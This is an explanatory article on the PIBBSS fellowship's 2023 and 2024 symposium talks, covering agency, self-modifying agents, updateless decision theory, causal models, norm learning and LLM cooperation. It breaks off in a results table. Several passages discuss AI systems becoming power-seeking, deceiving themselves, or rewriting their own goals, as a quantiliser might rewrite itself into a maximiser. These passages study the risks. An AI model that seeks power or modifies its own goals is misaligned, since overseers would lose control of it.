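# The PIBBSS fellowship symposium talks on AI alignment

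## What is the PIBBSS symposium, and which talks were recorded?

The PIBBSS symposium is a series of public online talks in which the fellows of an AI safety research programme present about three months of work. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The fellowship has run since 2022. It takes researchers, mostly at PhD or postdoctoral level, from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and law, and pairs most of them with a mentor who works on AI alignment. The first symposium took place in September 2023 and the second a year later. Recordings from both are online.

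Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The fellows use "agent" to mean a system that chooses actions in a way one can describe as pursuing goals, such as a foraging ant or perhaps a chess program. Many of the talks concern language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie today's AI assistants. Interpretability is the study of what the internal states of such a network represent and compute. Prosaic alignment is alignment work aimed at systems built with present machine-learning methods, as opposed to work on agents in general.

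### The reasoning behind the fellowship

Alignment researchers want to know how AI systems more capable than any present one will behave, but they cannot observe those systems yet, so they have to reason from stand-ins. Brains, insect colonies, markets and courts all show intelligent behaviour of some kind, and whole disciplines have long studied them. In its call for the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS described this approach as an "epistemic bet" that parallels between natural and artificial intelligence can help explain key aspects of the alignment problem. PIBBSS's original announcement, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, stated a more modest aim, which was to transfer knowledge towards building AI that is aligned with people.

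The bet can fail where the parallel doesn't hold. A colony of army ants does things that no single ant can do, and Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow who had studied those ants, asked whether groups of language models might likewise develop abilities that their members lack. But ants in a colony are close kin with a long shared evolutionary history, unlike copies of a language model, so similar group behaviour could have quite different causes in the two cases. PIBBSS had already asked researchers to stay alert to such disanalogies in its reflections on the 2022 fellowship. It also said it was sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake, and wanted each project to have a specific reason why its chosen field should bear on its question.

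The fellowship was also meant to bring new people into the field. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić call it "centrally a talent intervention" in *Retrospective*, their review of the 2023 round. They knew of no other programme that offered people from outside computer science a way into technical AI safety research. Symposium talks are therefore often progress reports by people who took up the subject a few months earlier, and some speakers later changed their minds or methods.

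### From a retreat to a symposium

The first cohort, in summer 2022, had 14 mentors and 20 fellows, whom PIBBSS chose from 121 applicants. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from the brain sciences and three from biology. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. Six fellows had known almost nothing about arguments for AI risk. The fellows spent twelve weeks on their projects, and a few weeks before the end they presented their work for feedback at a retreat near Prague with mentors and a few guests.

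The organisers judged that the research had gone fairly well but that too little of it was ready to share by the end of the summer, and they named this as perhaps the main thing to improve. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to write papers when a forum post would have reached readers sooner. When a reader asked why the 2022 review linked to none of the projects it praised, the organisers answered that some manuscripts were with academic venues, that other teams wanted to develop their work further before publishing, and that a few projects had only ever aimed to inform the mentor's own research. Worries about spreading hazardous information also played a part. One team had posted updates on the Alignment Forum, a website where much alignment research first appears.

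Ammann and Nešić redesigned the programme for 2023 with a focus on output. The 18 fellows, who shared 11 mentors, each wrote reports at the start, middle and end, setting out their goal, their plan and how the project might fail. They spent six weeks in a shared office in Prague and closed the summer with a public symposium, which drew about 170 different visitors. Ammann and Nešić thought the symposium was a useful addition because it brought the fellows' ideas into the wider discussion of AI safety and because giving a public talk helped the fellows with their next steps.

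No recordings of talks by the 2022 fellows seem to exist. PIBBSS's account of that year describes the presentations at the retreat and mentions no public event and no videos. Ammann and Nešić list the symposium among the changes they made after 2022, and the organisers called the 2024 event the second. (Two talks from 2022 do come up in the organisers' account, but the organisers gave those themselves, at other events, on the methods of alignment research.)

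### The programmes of 2023 and 2024

PIBBSS announced the first symposium for four consecutive evenings, 19 to 22 September 2023. Anyone could register and attend individual talks. Fellows spoke in blocks of three or four, with 30 minutes each, including questions. After each block, every speaker moved to a separate breakout room where listeners could continue the discussion. The second symposium, on 10 to 13 September 2024, kept the same format. PIBBSS again announced 30 minutes per fellow, but the timetable has a new talk starting every hour.

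Fifteen of the 18 fellows were on the 2023 programme. The three who were not are Erin Cooper, who worked on manipulation and trust between people and AI systems; Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who worked on the risks of systems made of several language models; and Sambita Modak, who applied evolutionary theory to language models. The talks often have different titles from the written projects, so the table gives both.

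| Speaker, 2023 | Talk as announced | Project as the organisers list it |
|---|---|---|
| Giles Howdle | Auto-Intentional Agency and AI Risk | Auto-Intentional Agency and AI Safety |
| George Deane | Allostasis emergence of auto-intentional agency | Auto-intentional AI; AI self-deception |
| Urte Laukaityte | No title yet | Memory and the Cognitive Light Cone of Artificial Systems |
| Aysja Johnson | Searching For a Science of Abstraction | Towards a science of abstraction |
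| Ninell Oldenburg | Agent, behave! | Learning and sustaining norms in normative equilibria |
| Matthew Lutz | Detecting emergent capabilities in multi-agent AI systems | How not to evolve a predatory AI superorganism? |
| Sammy Martin | An overview of AI misuse risks | Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse |
| Gabriel Weil | Tort Law as a tool for mitigating catastrophic risk | Same title; a published paper |
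| Guillaume Corlouer | The role of model degeneracy in the dynamics of SGD | Exploring stochastic gradient descent on singular model |
| Nischal Mainali | A Geometry Viewpoint for Interpretability | A Geometric Approach to Interpretability |
| Eleni Angelou | Studying Language Model Cognition | An Overview of Problems in the Study of Language Model Behavior |
| Cecilia Wood | Beyond vNM | Self-modification and non-vNM rational agents |
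| Martín Soto | Constructing Logically Updateless Decision Theory | Logically Updateless Decision-Making |
| Tom Ringstrom | No title yet | A mathematical model of deceptive policy optimization |
| Brady Pelkey | Causal approaches to agency and directedness | Same title |

SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. vNM refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms define the standard theory of rational choice.

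The 2024 cohort was smaller, with 12 fellows, and spent the full three months in London at LISA, an office that many AI safety researchers share. All 12 were on the programme, and Nischal Mainali, a 2023 fellow, gave the thirteenth talk. The 2024 symposium is the better documented of the two because PIBBSS included links with each fellow's entry in its review of that round.

| Speaker, 2024 | Talk as announced | Links in the organisers' review |
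|---|---|---|
| Nischal Mainali | Solvable models of in-context learning | None (2023 fellow) |
| Magdalena Wache | Factored Space Models | Video, full paper |
| Mateusz Bagiński | Fixing our concepts to understand minds and agency | Video, work in progress |
| Matthew A. Clarke | Features that Fire Together Wire Together | Video, forum post |
| Yevgeny Liokumovich | Minimum Description Length for singular models | Video |
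| Agustín Martinez Suñé | Are Neuro-Symbolic Approaches the Path to Safe LLM-Based Agents? | Video, website |
| Wesley Erickson | Heavy-tailed Noise & Stochastic Gradient Descent | Video |
| Nadine Spychala | Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence | Video |
| Shaun Raviv | What I've learned as a PIBBSS fellow | Personal website |
| Euan McLean | Searching for indicators of phenomenal consciousness in LLMs | Video, forum post |
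| Baram Sosis | Dynamics of LLM beliefs during chain-of-thought reasoning | Video |
| Aron Vallinder | Cultural Evolution of Cooperation in LLMs | Video |
| Jan Bauer | The geometry of in-context learning | Video |

The number of talk titles that name language models rose from one in 2023 to four in 2024, and the organisers also reported more work on present-day machine-learning systems than the year before. Few talks in the first programme covered social systems. Ammann and Nešić explained that the fellowship had attracted more people from neuroscience, dynamical systems, evolutionary theory and the philosophy of nature than from the study of societies, though they still thought there was something to learn from societies.

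### Finding a recording and the paper behind it

In both years PIBBSS promised to record "most" talks and post them on its YouTube page. For 2023 the organisers point to the recordings as a group and don't identify which of the fifteen talks they include. For 2024 they wrote that videos from all fellows were available, but only 11 of the 12 fellows have links. The exception is Raviv, a journalist who used the fellowship to prepare for writing about AI safety.

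To find the written version of a talk, it helps to search by the speaker's name, because the titles can differ. Clarke's talk on features that fire together, for example, became a forum post called "Compositionality and Ambiguity". The post is listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* tag page and went up some months after the symposium. Written versions often came out later because the talks were held at the end of the summer. Where a talk and its paper differ, the paper is usually the better guide to the fellow's final view. Some projects have no paper, and the organisers link only a video for Sosis, Bauer, Erickson and Spychala.

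### The cohorts since 2025

PIBBSS planned the 2025 fellowship for early June to early September and added a track on cooperation between AI systems. In its call for applications, it said it had supported around 50 researchers so far, which matches the total for the first three cohorts. By the time it invited applications for summer 2026, the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship was still called PIBBSS. PrincInt offered the 2026 fellows three months in London, from June to September, with $4,000 a month and help with housing.

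PIBBSS does not seem to have published a symposium programme for either of these cohorts, as it did in 2023 and 2024, and no speaker list or recordings have been found. The fellows may well have given talks, since the fellowship is still designed to end with a symposium. Any videos would most likely be on the same YouTube page.

PIBBSS lists the next symposium as the close of its first winter cohort, when about 20 researchers based in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 will present their work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, PrincInt earlier joined the University of Cape Town and two other organisations in a fellowship for junior researchers there, which AI Safety South Africa ran on the model of the PIBBSS programme.

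### How well the fellowship works

Most of what is known about the programme's results comes from its organisers. For 2022, they estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They believed the programme had made a significant difference to 12 fellows that would not have happened without it. Some of these fellows had changed their research direction or career. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done instead, including six who said it was better.

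The 2023 review relies on testimonials, most of them warm, rather than figures, though it includes the organisers' estimate that the average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", short for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network piece by piece.

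By mid-2026 the organisation counted more than 73 alumni. It names Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard among the places they went. It does not say how many went to each, or how many returned to their old field.

These surveys and estimates come from the organisers and have no comparison group, so they cannot show what the fellowship caused. PIBBSS selects people who are able and already motivated to work on AI safety, and some of them would have entered the field without the fellowship. In 2022, four of the twenty fellows already had technical experience in it. The mentors were rating projects they had helped to supervise. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better evidence, and in 2022 about twenty people reached the interviews but got no offer. The organisers' reviews do not include such a comparison.

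In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024) explains a $25,000 grant. Kidd works at MATS, which also trains AI safety researchers. He thinks PIBBSS supports basic research that has a low chance of success but might prove critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects. He also credits it with a decent record of bringing in experienced academics from other fields. Of the three pieces of work he singles out, two were on the 2023 programme, Soto's on decision theory and Weil's on tort law. The third, Adam Shai's use of a branch of physics to study what language models represent, was on neither programme. Kidd says he doesn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather defer to experts.

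One commenter on the post doubted its central argument. The commenter argued that AI developers rely on methods that work only if AI improves gradually, and that these methods will probably be enough if it does. If AI improves suddenly, the commenter thought, developers will most likely keep using the same methods anyway, and unused basic research will not help. Such research would matter only if it produced evidence strong enough to make developers stop, or a method so good that they preferred it even in the gradual case, and the commenter thought both unlikely. The objection is stronger against research meant purely as insurance than against research that improves methods already in use. Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, replied to Kidd that such basic research is very likely to inform near-term alignment research as well.

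Kidd had three reservations, including that his money would make less difference at PIBBSS, which already had a large budget and a track record, than at a smaller, more speculative project. He also feared that PIBBSS was moving away from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability, and urged it to "embrace the weird". Ammann, who had stepped down from the leadership that June, replied that after two years she had not been entirely happy with the concrete research outputs. She had seen appealing theories come to nothing because they had no contact with experiment. She therefore favoured giving roughly 10 to 15 per cent of places to empirical machine-learning projects, and would begin to worry above 20 per cent. A mentor from interpretability argued for a similar share because theorists and experimenters learn from being around each other. The organisation has remained interested in interpretability,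 and in 2026 it advertised two-year posts on the field's mathematical foundations at the Fields Institute in Toronto.

Kidd still had a reservation about how PIBBSS picks its fellows and projects, which he had not examined. He asked PIBBSS to publish the process so that others could criticise it. Von Stengel agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS was not doing it very well.

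## What do the talks say about what an agent is and how it should decide?

Giles Howdle and then George Deane opened the first symposium with talks on auto-intentional agency, the kind of agency a system has when it represents itself as having beliefs and goals. PIBBSS (2023) scheduled Cecilia Wood and Martín Soto for the last evening. Both studied how an agent should choose when it can also change how it chooses. A year later, Magdalena Wache presented a mathematical language for cause and effect that might one day help define what an agent is.

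### Systems that see themselves as agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, one could calculate from the physics of its circuits, assume that it works as its programmers designed it to, or assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what such a player would do. The first two methods are not much use to a human opponent in the middle of a game, who does better with the third, which Dennett called the intentional stance. On his view, if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

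Many readers find that unsatisfying because it seems to make agency depend on who is looking. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) accepts that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that the same is true of whether something belongs to any category. Howdle and Deane's idea avoids some of this difficulty, because whether a system contains and uses a model of itself as an agent depends on its internal workings. Researchers could investigate that without first agreeing on what agency is.

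Ammann and Nešić argue, only in outline, that a system that applies the intentional stance to itself may learn to plan effectively by doing so, and may then become power-seeking. Each step of the argument needs its own support.

It is hard to tell whether a system sees itself this way. Language models readily produce sentences such as "I want to help", but this is weak evidence because they learned from text by people who talk about themselves like that. The self-description would have to guide what the system does. One test would be to find the internal state that encodes it, alter that state and see whether the system's plans change.

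Self-description could plausibly help some systems plan better. Anyone who plans far ahead has to predict their own later behaviour, and the intentional stance lets them do so with little effort. A person who plans to run a marathon in spring can assume they will still want to in January and leave the details of each training run until then. A system that works for weeks in a changing environment might benefit in the same way. But planning doesn't require a self-model in general, since a chess program searches through its own future moves extremely well without attributing any beliefs to itself. The title of Deane's talk points to allostasis, the way a body regulates itself by anticipating its needs, as the origin of this kind of agency. That may be a good account of animals, but a language model has no body to keep alive, so its self-model, if it has one, would need a different origin.

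The self-model could also be wrong. In a separate project, Deane explored whether AI systems could have something similar to "motivated inattention", a mechanism that cognitive scientists connect with delusional beliefs about oneself. If they could, asking a system what its goals are would be a poor way to find out.

The step from planning to seeking power is the weakest. The usual argument is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a good planner will tend to acquire them. That argument applies to any capable planner with ambitious goals, with or without a self-model. Depending on what it contains, a self-model could even make a system less likely to seek power. If a system represents itself as an assistant that asks before spending money, and plans on that basis, it will plan to ask. Howdle and Deane's idea gives a good reason to look for self-models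 in capable systems, but a much weaker reason to expect those systems to seek power.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A system that represents its own goals might be able to edit them. Wood asked what happens when an agent can do this, and in particular whether one built to pursue its goals gently would continue to do so.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice starts from an agent that chooses between lotteries, such as a bicycle for certain or an even chance of a holiday. Suppose its preferences meet four conditions:

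- It can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses its preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can then assign every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To calculate expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

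Von Neumann–Morgenstern theory treats an agent's utility function as fixed. If the agent can rewrite that function, the outcome depends on whether it judges the change by its present values or its future ones. An agent that values only paperclips and judges by its present values will refuse to value staples instead, because fewer paperclips would result. If it judged by its future values, it could rewrite itself to be satisfied with whatever happens. According to Ammann and Nešić, Wood found that the formalism of a self-modifying agent is broader than the von Neumann–Morgenstern one.

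In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or turn itself into agents, that think similarly in that respect. The paperclip agent is stable in what it values. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, is not stable in how it chooses. If it accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 80, building another satisficer meets that threshold, but so does building a maximiser that it expects to reach 95, and nothing in its rule favours the satisficer. Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively consistent, since it would approve a copy of itself, but not reflectively stable.

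This matters for safety because some researchers hope to avoid extreme behaviour by building agents that don't maximise. Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, the quantiliser. It starts with a list of actions and the probability that, for example, a person would choose each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top tenth, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, so a disaster that a person would cause once in a million choices happens at most once in 100,000. Quantilisers fall outside the standard theory because they often take an action they rank below another.

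A quantiliser would probably not stay mild forever. If one of its available actions is to rewrite itself as a maximiser, that action will tend to rank highly, because a maximiser would do very well by the quantiliser's own measure. If a person would choose it once in 100,000 decisions, the quantiliser will choose it about once in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63 per cent, and the resulting maximiser would have every reason to stay as it is. The designers could remove the option, or start from a list of actions that never included it, but then the protection comes from the designers and not from quantilising.

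Wood set out to show whether agents of roughly this kind would preserve their mildness. Ammann and Nešić report the question but not her answer, which matters most for safety. They quote a mentor who learned two theorems from a fellow that year. The first is that "weak" reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, which roughly means that an agent carries out the plans it makes. The second gives necessary and sufficient conditions for strong reflective stability. The subject fits Wood's talk, but the quotation is anonymous and the organisers don't say whose theorems they were.

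### Choosing as if one did not yet know

Some agents predictably abandon their own plans. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for the $100.

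Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that updates, or recalculates using the result of the toss, will refuse. Yet before the toss, the same agent would have chosen to commit itself to paying, or to rewrite itself as an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, removes the conflict. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions such an agent has no reason to modify itself. The proof is short for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, any behaviour it could produce by modifying itself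 is also available without doing so. But no realistic agent can settle its response to every possible situation in advance.

An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such traps don't arise. They also have to assume that the agent can judge how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the second assumption by allowing errors in this judgment that average out to zero as the agent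 learns.

Soto worked on a harder version of the problem, in which the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. For an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, even and odd are equally likely, so the paying policy is again worth $4,950. But unlike the coin flip, the digit could not have turned out differently, and a fast enough computer could calculate it almost at once. To be updateless here, the agent has to choose from the standpoint of some earlier state of ignorance, and it isn't clear which. *Two Types of Updatelessness* says the agent should be ignorant enough to pay but still know enough to understand the game.

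The natural tool is logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies two problems with building an agent on it. The agent cannot be updateless about computations, and it never tests its beliefs about actions it doesn't take. An agent offered $5 or $10 might keep taking the $5 because of a false belief about what would happen if it took the $10. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests running the inductor briefly and using it to choose a policy for how to use the results of a longer run. This handles many cases, though the post expresses doubt that it offers much insight.

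Soto and his co-author Abram Demski looked for an algorithm that would do better. One difficulty is that such an agent learns by thinking as well as by observing, so its policy has to cover every state of belief it might reach. A full description of its beliefs is far longer than any statement it has yet assigned a probability to. The agent therefore needs rules for extending its beliefs from short statements to very long ones. Soto proposed that, to the extent the agent believes something about all numbers, it should believe it about each particular number, however long.

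Ammann and Nešić say that the algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, and that the project also mapped which properties conflict. Two years later, Demski and colleagues were harsher, writing that the work made it possible to specify an updateless theory for agents of this kind, but "not a very good one". The work also produced no proof that the agent would leave itself unmodified, which was one of Soto's stated requirements.

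The main conflict is between learning and commitment. In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems*, Soto (2024) argues that letting an action depend on new information helps an agent respond well but also lets others exploit it. The game of chicken shows both effects. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel beats one who reacts to what he sees. So each driver has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do, but if both commit, they crash. An agent can't solve this by studying the situation first and then deciding which facts to ignore, because that decision already depends on the facts. It can commit to ignoring only some facts, but it still has to choose which ones based on what it believed at the start.

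Those early beliefs may be terrible, because a logical inductor that has barely begun computing can believe almost anything. A commitment made at that point could bind the agent to a mistake. Demski and colleagues offer a partial remedy in another version of the mugging, with stakes of $10 and $100. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those particular tosses, an updateless agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of the losing side exceeds 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. An updateless agent can thus make full use of evidence when doing so doesn't worsen its results in other possible situations. Nobody has yet worked out how to get the same behaviour when the evidence comes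 from the agent's own calculations.

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's post, arguing that updatelessness never requires an agent to avoid information, because the agent can learn everything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his problem was which actions should depend on which information. Agents that start with different beliefs will answer that differently and may end up in conflict. He also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the problem, since beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* defines "open-minded" updatelessness as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating. A supporter of this approach made the narrower point that if an agent knows of a specific reason why its policy would do harm, the theory can itself recommend dropping the policy.

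Another reader suggested that agents should update on their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never be penalised for thinking clearly, and it would still pay in the coin version. It would lose in the pi version, but the reader accepted this because such situations seem rare. Soto replied that hard bargaining between AI systems could have the same structure, and that some systems might exploit those that update. If such bargaining is rarer than he suggests, the proposal's benefits seem to outweigh the loss in the pi version.

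The comments also raise a question about the anonymous mentor's theorem. One commenter pointed out that a "sophisticated" chooser, in the philosophers' sense, foresees that it will refuse to pay and so never plans to, which makes it dynamically consistent even though it refuses. Wei Dai answered that before the toss it would rewrite itself as an agent that pays. If dynamic consistency means only keeping to one's plans, it doesn't guarantee that an agent will want to remain as it is. The theorem must therefore use either a stricter definition of dynamic consistency or a form of stability weak enough to allow such rewriting.

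### Causes at different levels of description

When people call something an agent, they usually mean that its goals or beliefs cause its behaviour. But goals and beliefs summarise what happens in neurons or circuits, and standard causal models handle summaries badly. Brady Pelkey's 2023 project compared causal models of agents with richer, less formal accounts of intentional action. Wache's 2024 project dealt with the underlying mathematics. The full paper, *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), develops a framework that Garrabrant introduced in 2021. Wache wrote most of the paper and clarified how the framework relates to causal graphs.

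A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A test called d-separation determines from the arrows which variables should be independent of each other. Ideally, the graph captures exactly the independences that hold in the data.

That fails when one variable is a summary of others. For example, the energies of all the particles in a gas exactly determine its temperature, which a slightly inaccurate thermometer measures. Once you know either the energies or the temperature, learning the other doesn't help you predict the thermometer's reading any better. D-separation obeys a rule by which the reading would then have to be independent of both. But the reading does depend on the temperature, so no causal graph can represent all three variables correctly.

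A factored space model starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of the factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

Two bits show how this differs from ordinary independence. Let A and B be independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Let X equal A, and let Y be "A xor B", which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. The history of X is {A} and the history of Y is {A, B}. They share A, so X and Y are not structurally independent. If B is fair, however, they are statistically independent, because Y is 1 half the time whatever X is. Now let B come up 1 with probability 0.6. When X is 0, Y is 1 with probability 0.6, and when X is 1, with probability 0.4. Knowing X now helps to predict Y. Their independence was a coincidence of B's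 being exactly fair. (The paper uses the same construction but biases A, which by itself would leave X and Y independent. The slip doesn't affect the theorems.)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. Checking every choice in some small region is enough, because independence amounts to a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

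Conditioning on an event needs more care because it can make factors depend on each other. If you learn that two coins landed the same way, you can infer one from the other, so the history of the first coin, given that event, includes both coins. This adjustment gives the right results for the gas, where the factors are the particle energies and the thermometer's error. Given the temperature, the reading varies only with the error and the energies vary only among themselves, so the histories of the reading and the energies don't overlap. Given the energies, the temperature is fixed, so its history is empty. With nothing given, the histories of the temperature and the reading overlap.

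The framework can also represent every independence that a causal graph represents. To convert a graph, one gives each node a separate factor for each combination of its parents' values. A lamp with two on-off switches gets four factors, one for what it would do at each setting of the switches. D-separation in the graph then matches structural independence in the model exactly. One variable also comes before another in time if its history is only part of the other's, as temperature comes before a thermometer reading.

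The weakest point is the choice of factors. Every probability distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and usually many others, so the data alone can't determine which model describes the real causes. The theorems are about independence, and the paper doesn't develop an account of interventions, a major use of causal graphs. It also covers only finite sets of possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues think a theory of causes across levels may help us understand agents through Dennett's intentional stance, or as systems whose actions depend on their model of the consequences. They mention neural networks as another possible use, but the paper doesn't apply the framework to agents or neural networks.

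## What do the talks draw from societies, ant colonies and law?

An agent that decides sensibly on its own can still do badly in a group. PIBBSS scheduled three talks about groups and institutions for the second evening of its 2023 symposium. Ninell Oldenburg spoke on how agents could learn social rules, Matthew Lutz on what army ants suggest about groups of language models, and Gabriel Weil on tort law, which makes people who harm others pay compensation. A year later, Aron Vallinder presented experiments on whether language models become more cooperative over generations.

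### Learning rules by watching

Oldenburg's agents assume that a shared set of rules exists and that most others obey it, and they work out what the rules are from who complies and who doesn't. Similarly, someone new to an office who notices that nobody touches food with a name on it can guess that there is a rule. Because the agents assume that the rules are shared, they don't have to guess what every other agent believes about them, which would be harder.

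The inference uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a rule against picking apples on a neighbour's land. A passer-by leaves the apples alone with probability 0.9 if the rule exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each time someone leaves the apples, the odds in favour of the rule grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five people have done so, the odds are about 19 to 1, so the newcomer is about 95 per cent sure. A single theft then multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and lowers the newcomer's confidence to 79 per cent.

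Most imaginable rules don't exist, so a sensible learner starts out doubtful. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) gave each possible rule a starting probability of 5 per cent. With the numbers above, 0.9 and 0.5, five compliant acts would raise that only to 50 per cent, and about ten would raise it to 95. Instead of using fixed numbers like these, each of their agents calculates how valuable every action would be to someone who follows the rule, and assumes that others choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its value. Walking past a ripe apple is therefore much better evidence of a rule than walking past an empty field.

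Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulated orchard built with DeepMind's Melting Pot software. Agents earn a reward for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Cleaning the river takes a little effort and helps everyone. Up to five of 68 possible rules were in force. They included a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted, and a duty for farmers to pay the cleaners in apples.

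After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, a newcomer had learned 83 per cent of the five rules on average. Earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules the newcomer believed in were real. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was forbidden. It also tended to miss the farmers' duty to pay. A farmer had to run after a cleaner to hand over the apples, and the newcomer often took this difficulty as a sign that the duty didn't exist.

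With all five rules, the group's total reward kept rising and few fields dried out, while without them the fields dried out quickly. Much of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river, since a ban on picking apples where few were left had little effect.

Whether the rules lasted depended on their type. In one experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and each time one died, a newcomer who knew none of the rules replaced it. The ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while the duties died out even when agents lived for 600. Each duty applied to a single role, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. The design probably made this worse, because every 10 steps the agents drew a new set of rules to follow, weighted by how likely they thought each rule was. An agent could drop the duty to clean the river while on its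 way there, which left the others with less to observe.

Three agents that started without any rules also converged on shared ones, but many of these were useless. A ban on moving while facing east seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. The method would identify a group's harmful rules as readily as its good ones.

The agents also wanted to comply, because Oldenburg and Tan made them lose as much reward for breaking a rule as they gained from an apple. Oldenburg and Tan reply that designers can often build machines that want to follow norms, and that punishment could motivate the rest. But making language models reliably want to comply is much of the alignment problem, so the method is more useful for teaching the rules to a system that already wants to follow them. Even then, real societies don't supply a list of 68 candidate rules, though Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models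 could help by handling rules written in ordinary language.

### Do language models learn to be generous?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play the donor game. They gave the agents no built-in reason to behave well and told each one to finish with as many units of a resource as possible.

Each player starts with 10 units. In every round the players form random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, may give away any part of what it has. The recipient gets twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round, and recipients become donors. No two players meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. A donor can benefit from giving only if a reputation for generosity makes others generous to it, which is called indirect reciprocity. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives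 everything, the average after 12 rounds is 30,720, because the total grows by half in the first round and doubles in each of the other 11.

Before choosing how much to give, the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away last time, what the player who received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. This helps the donor tell a selfish player from one that gave little because its partner was selfish.

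Twelve copies of the same model play together, each following a one-sentence strategy it wrote. The six richest survive to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, and adapt those strategies to write their own. The models never change, so only the written strategies evolve. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten-generation experiment five times for each of three models from 2024. They also tried a version in which a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

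| Model | Average change in donations per generation, best run | Share of encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Higher |
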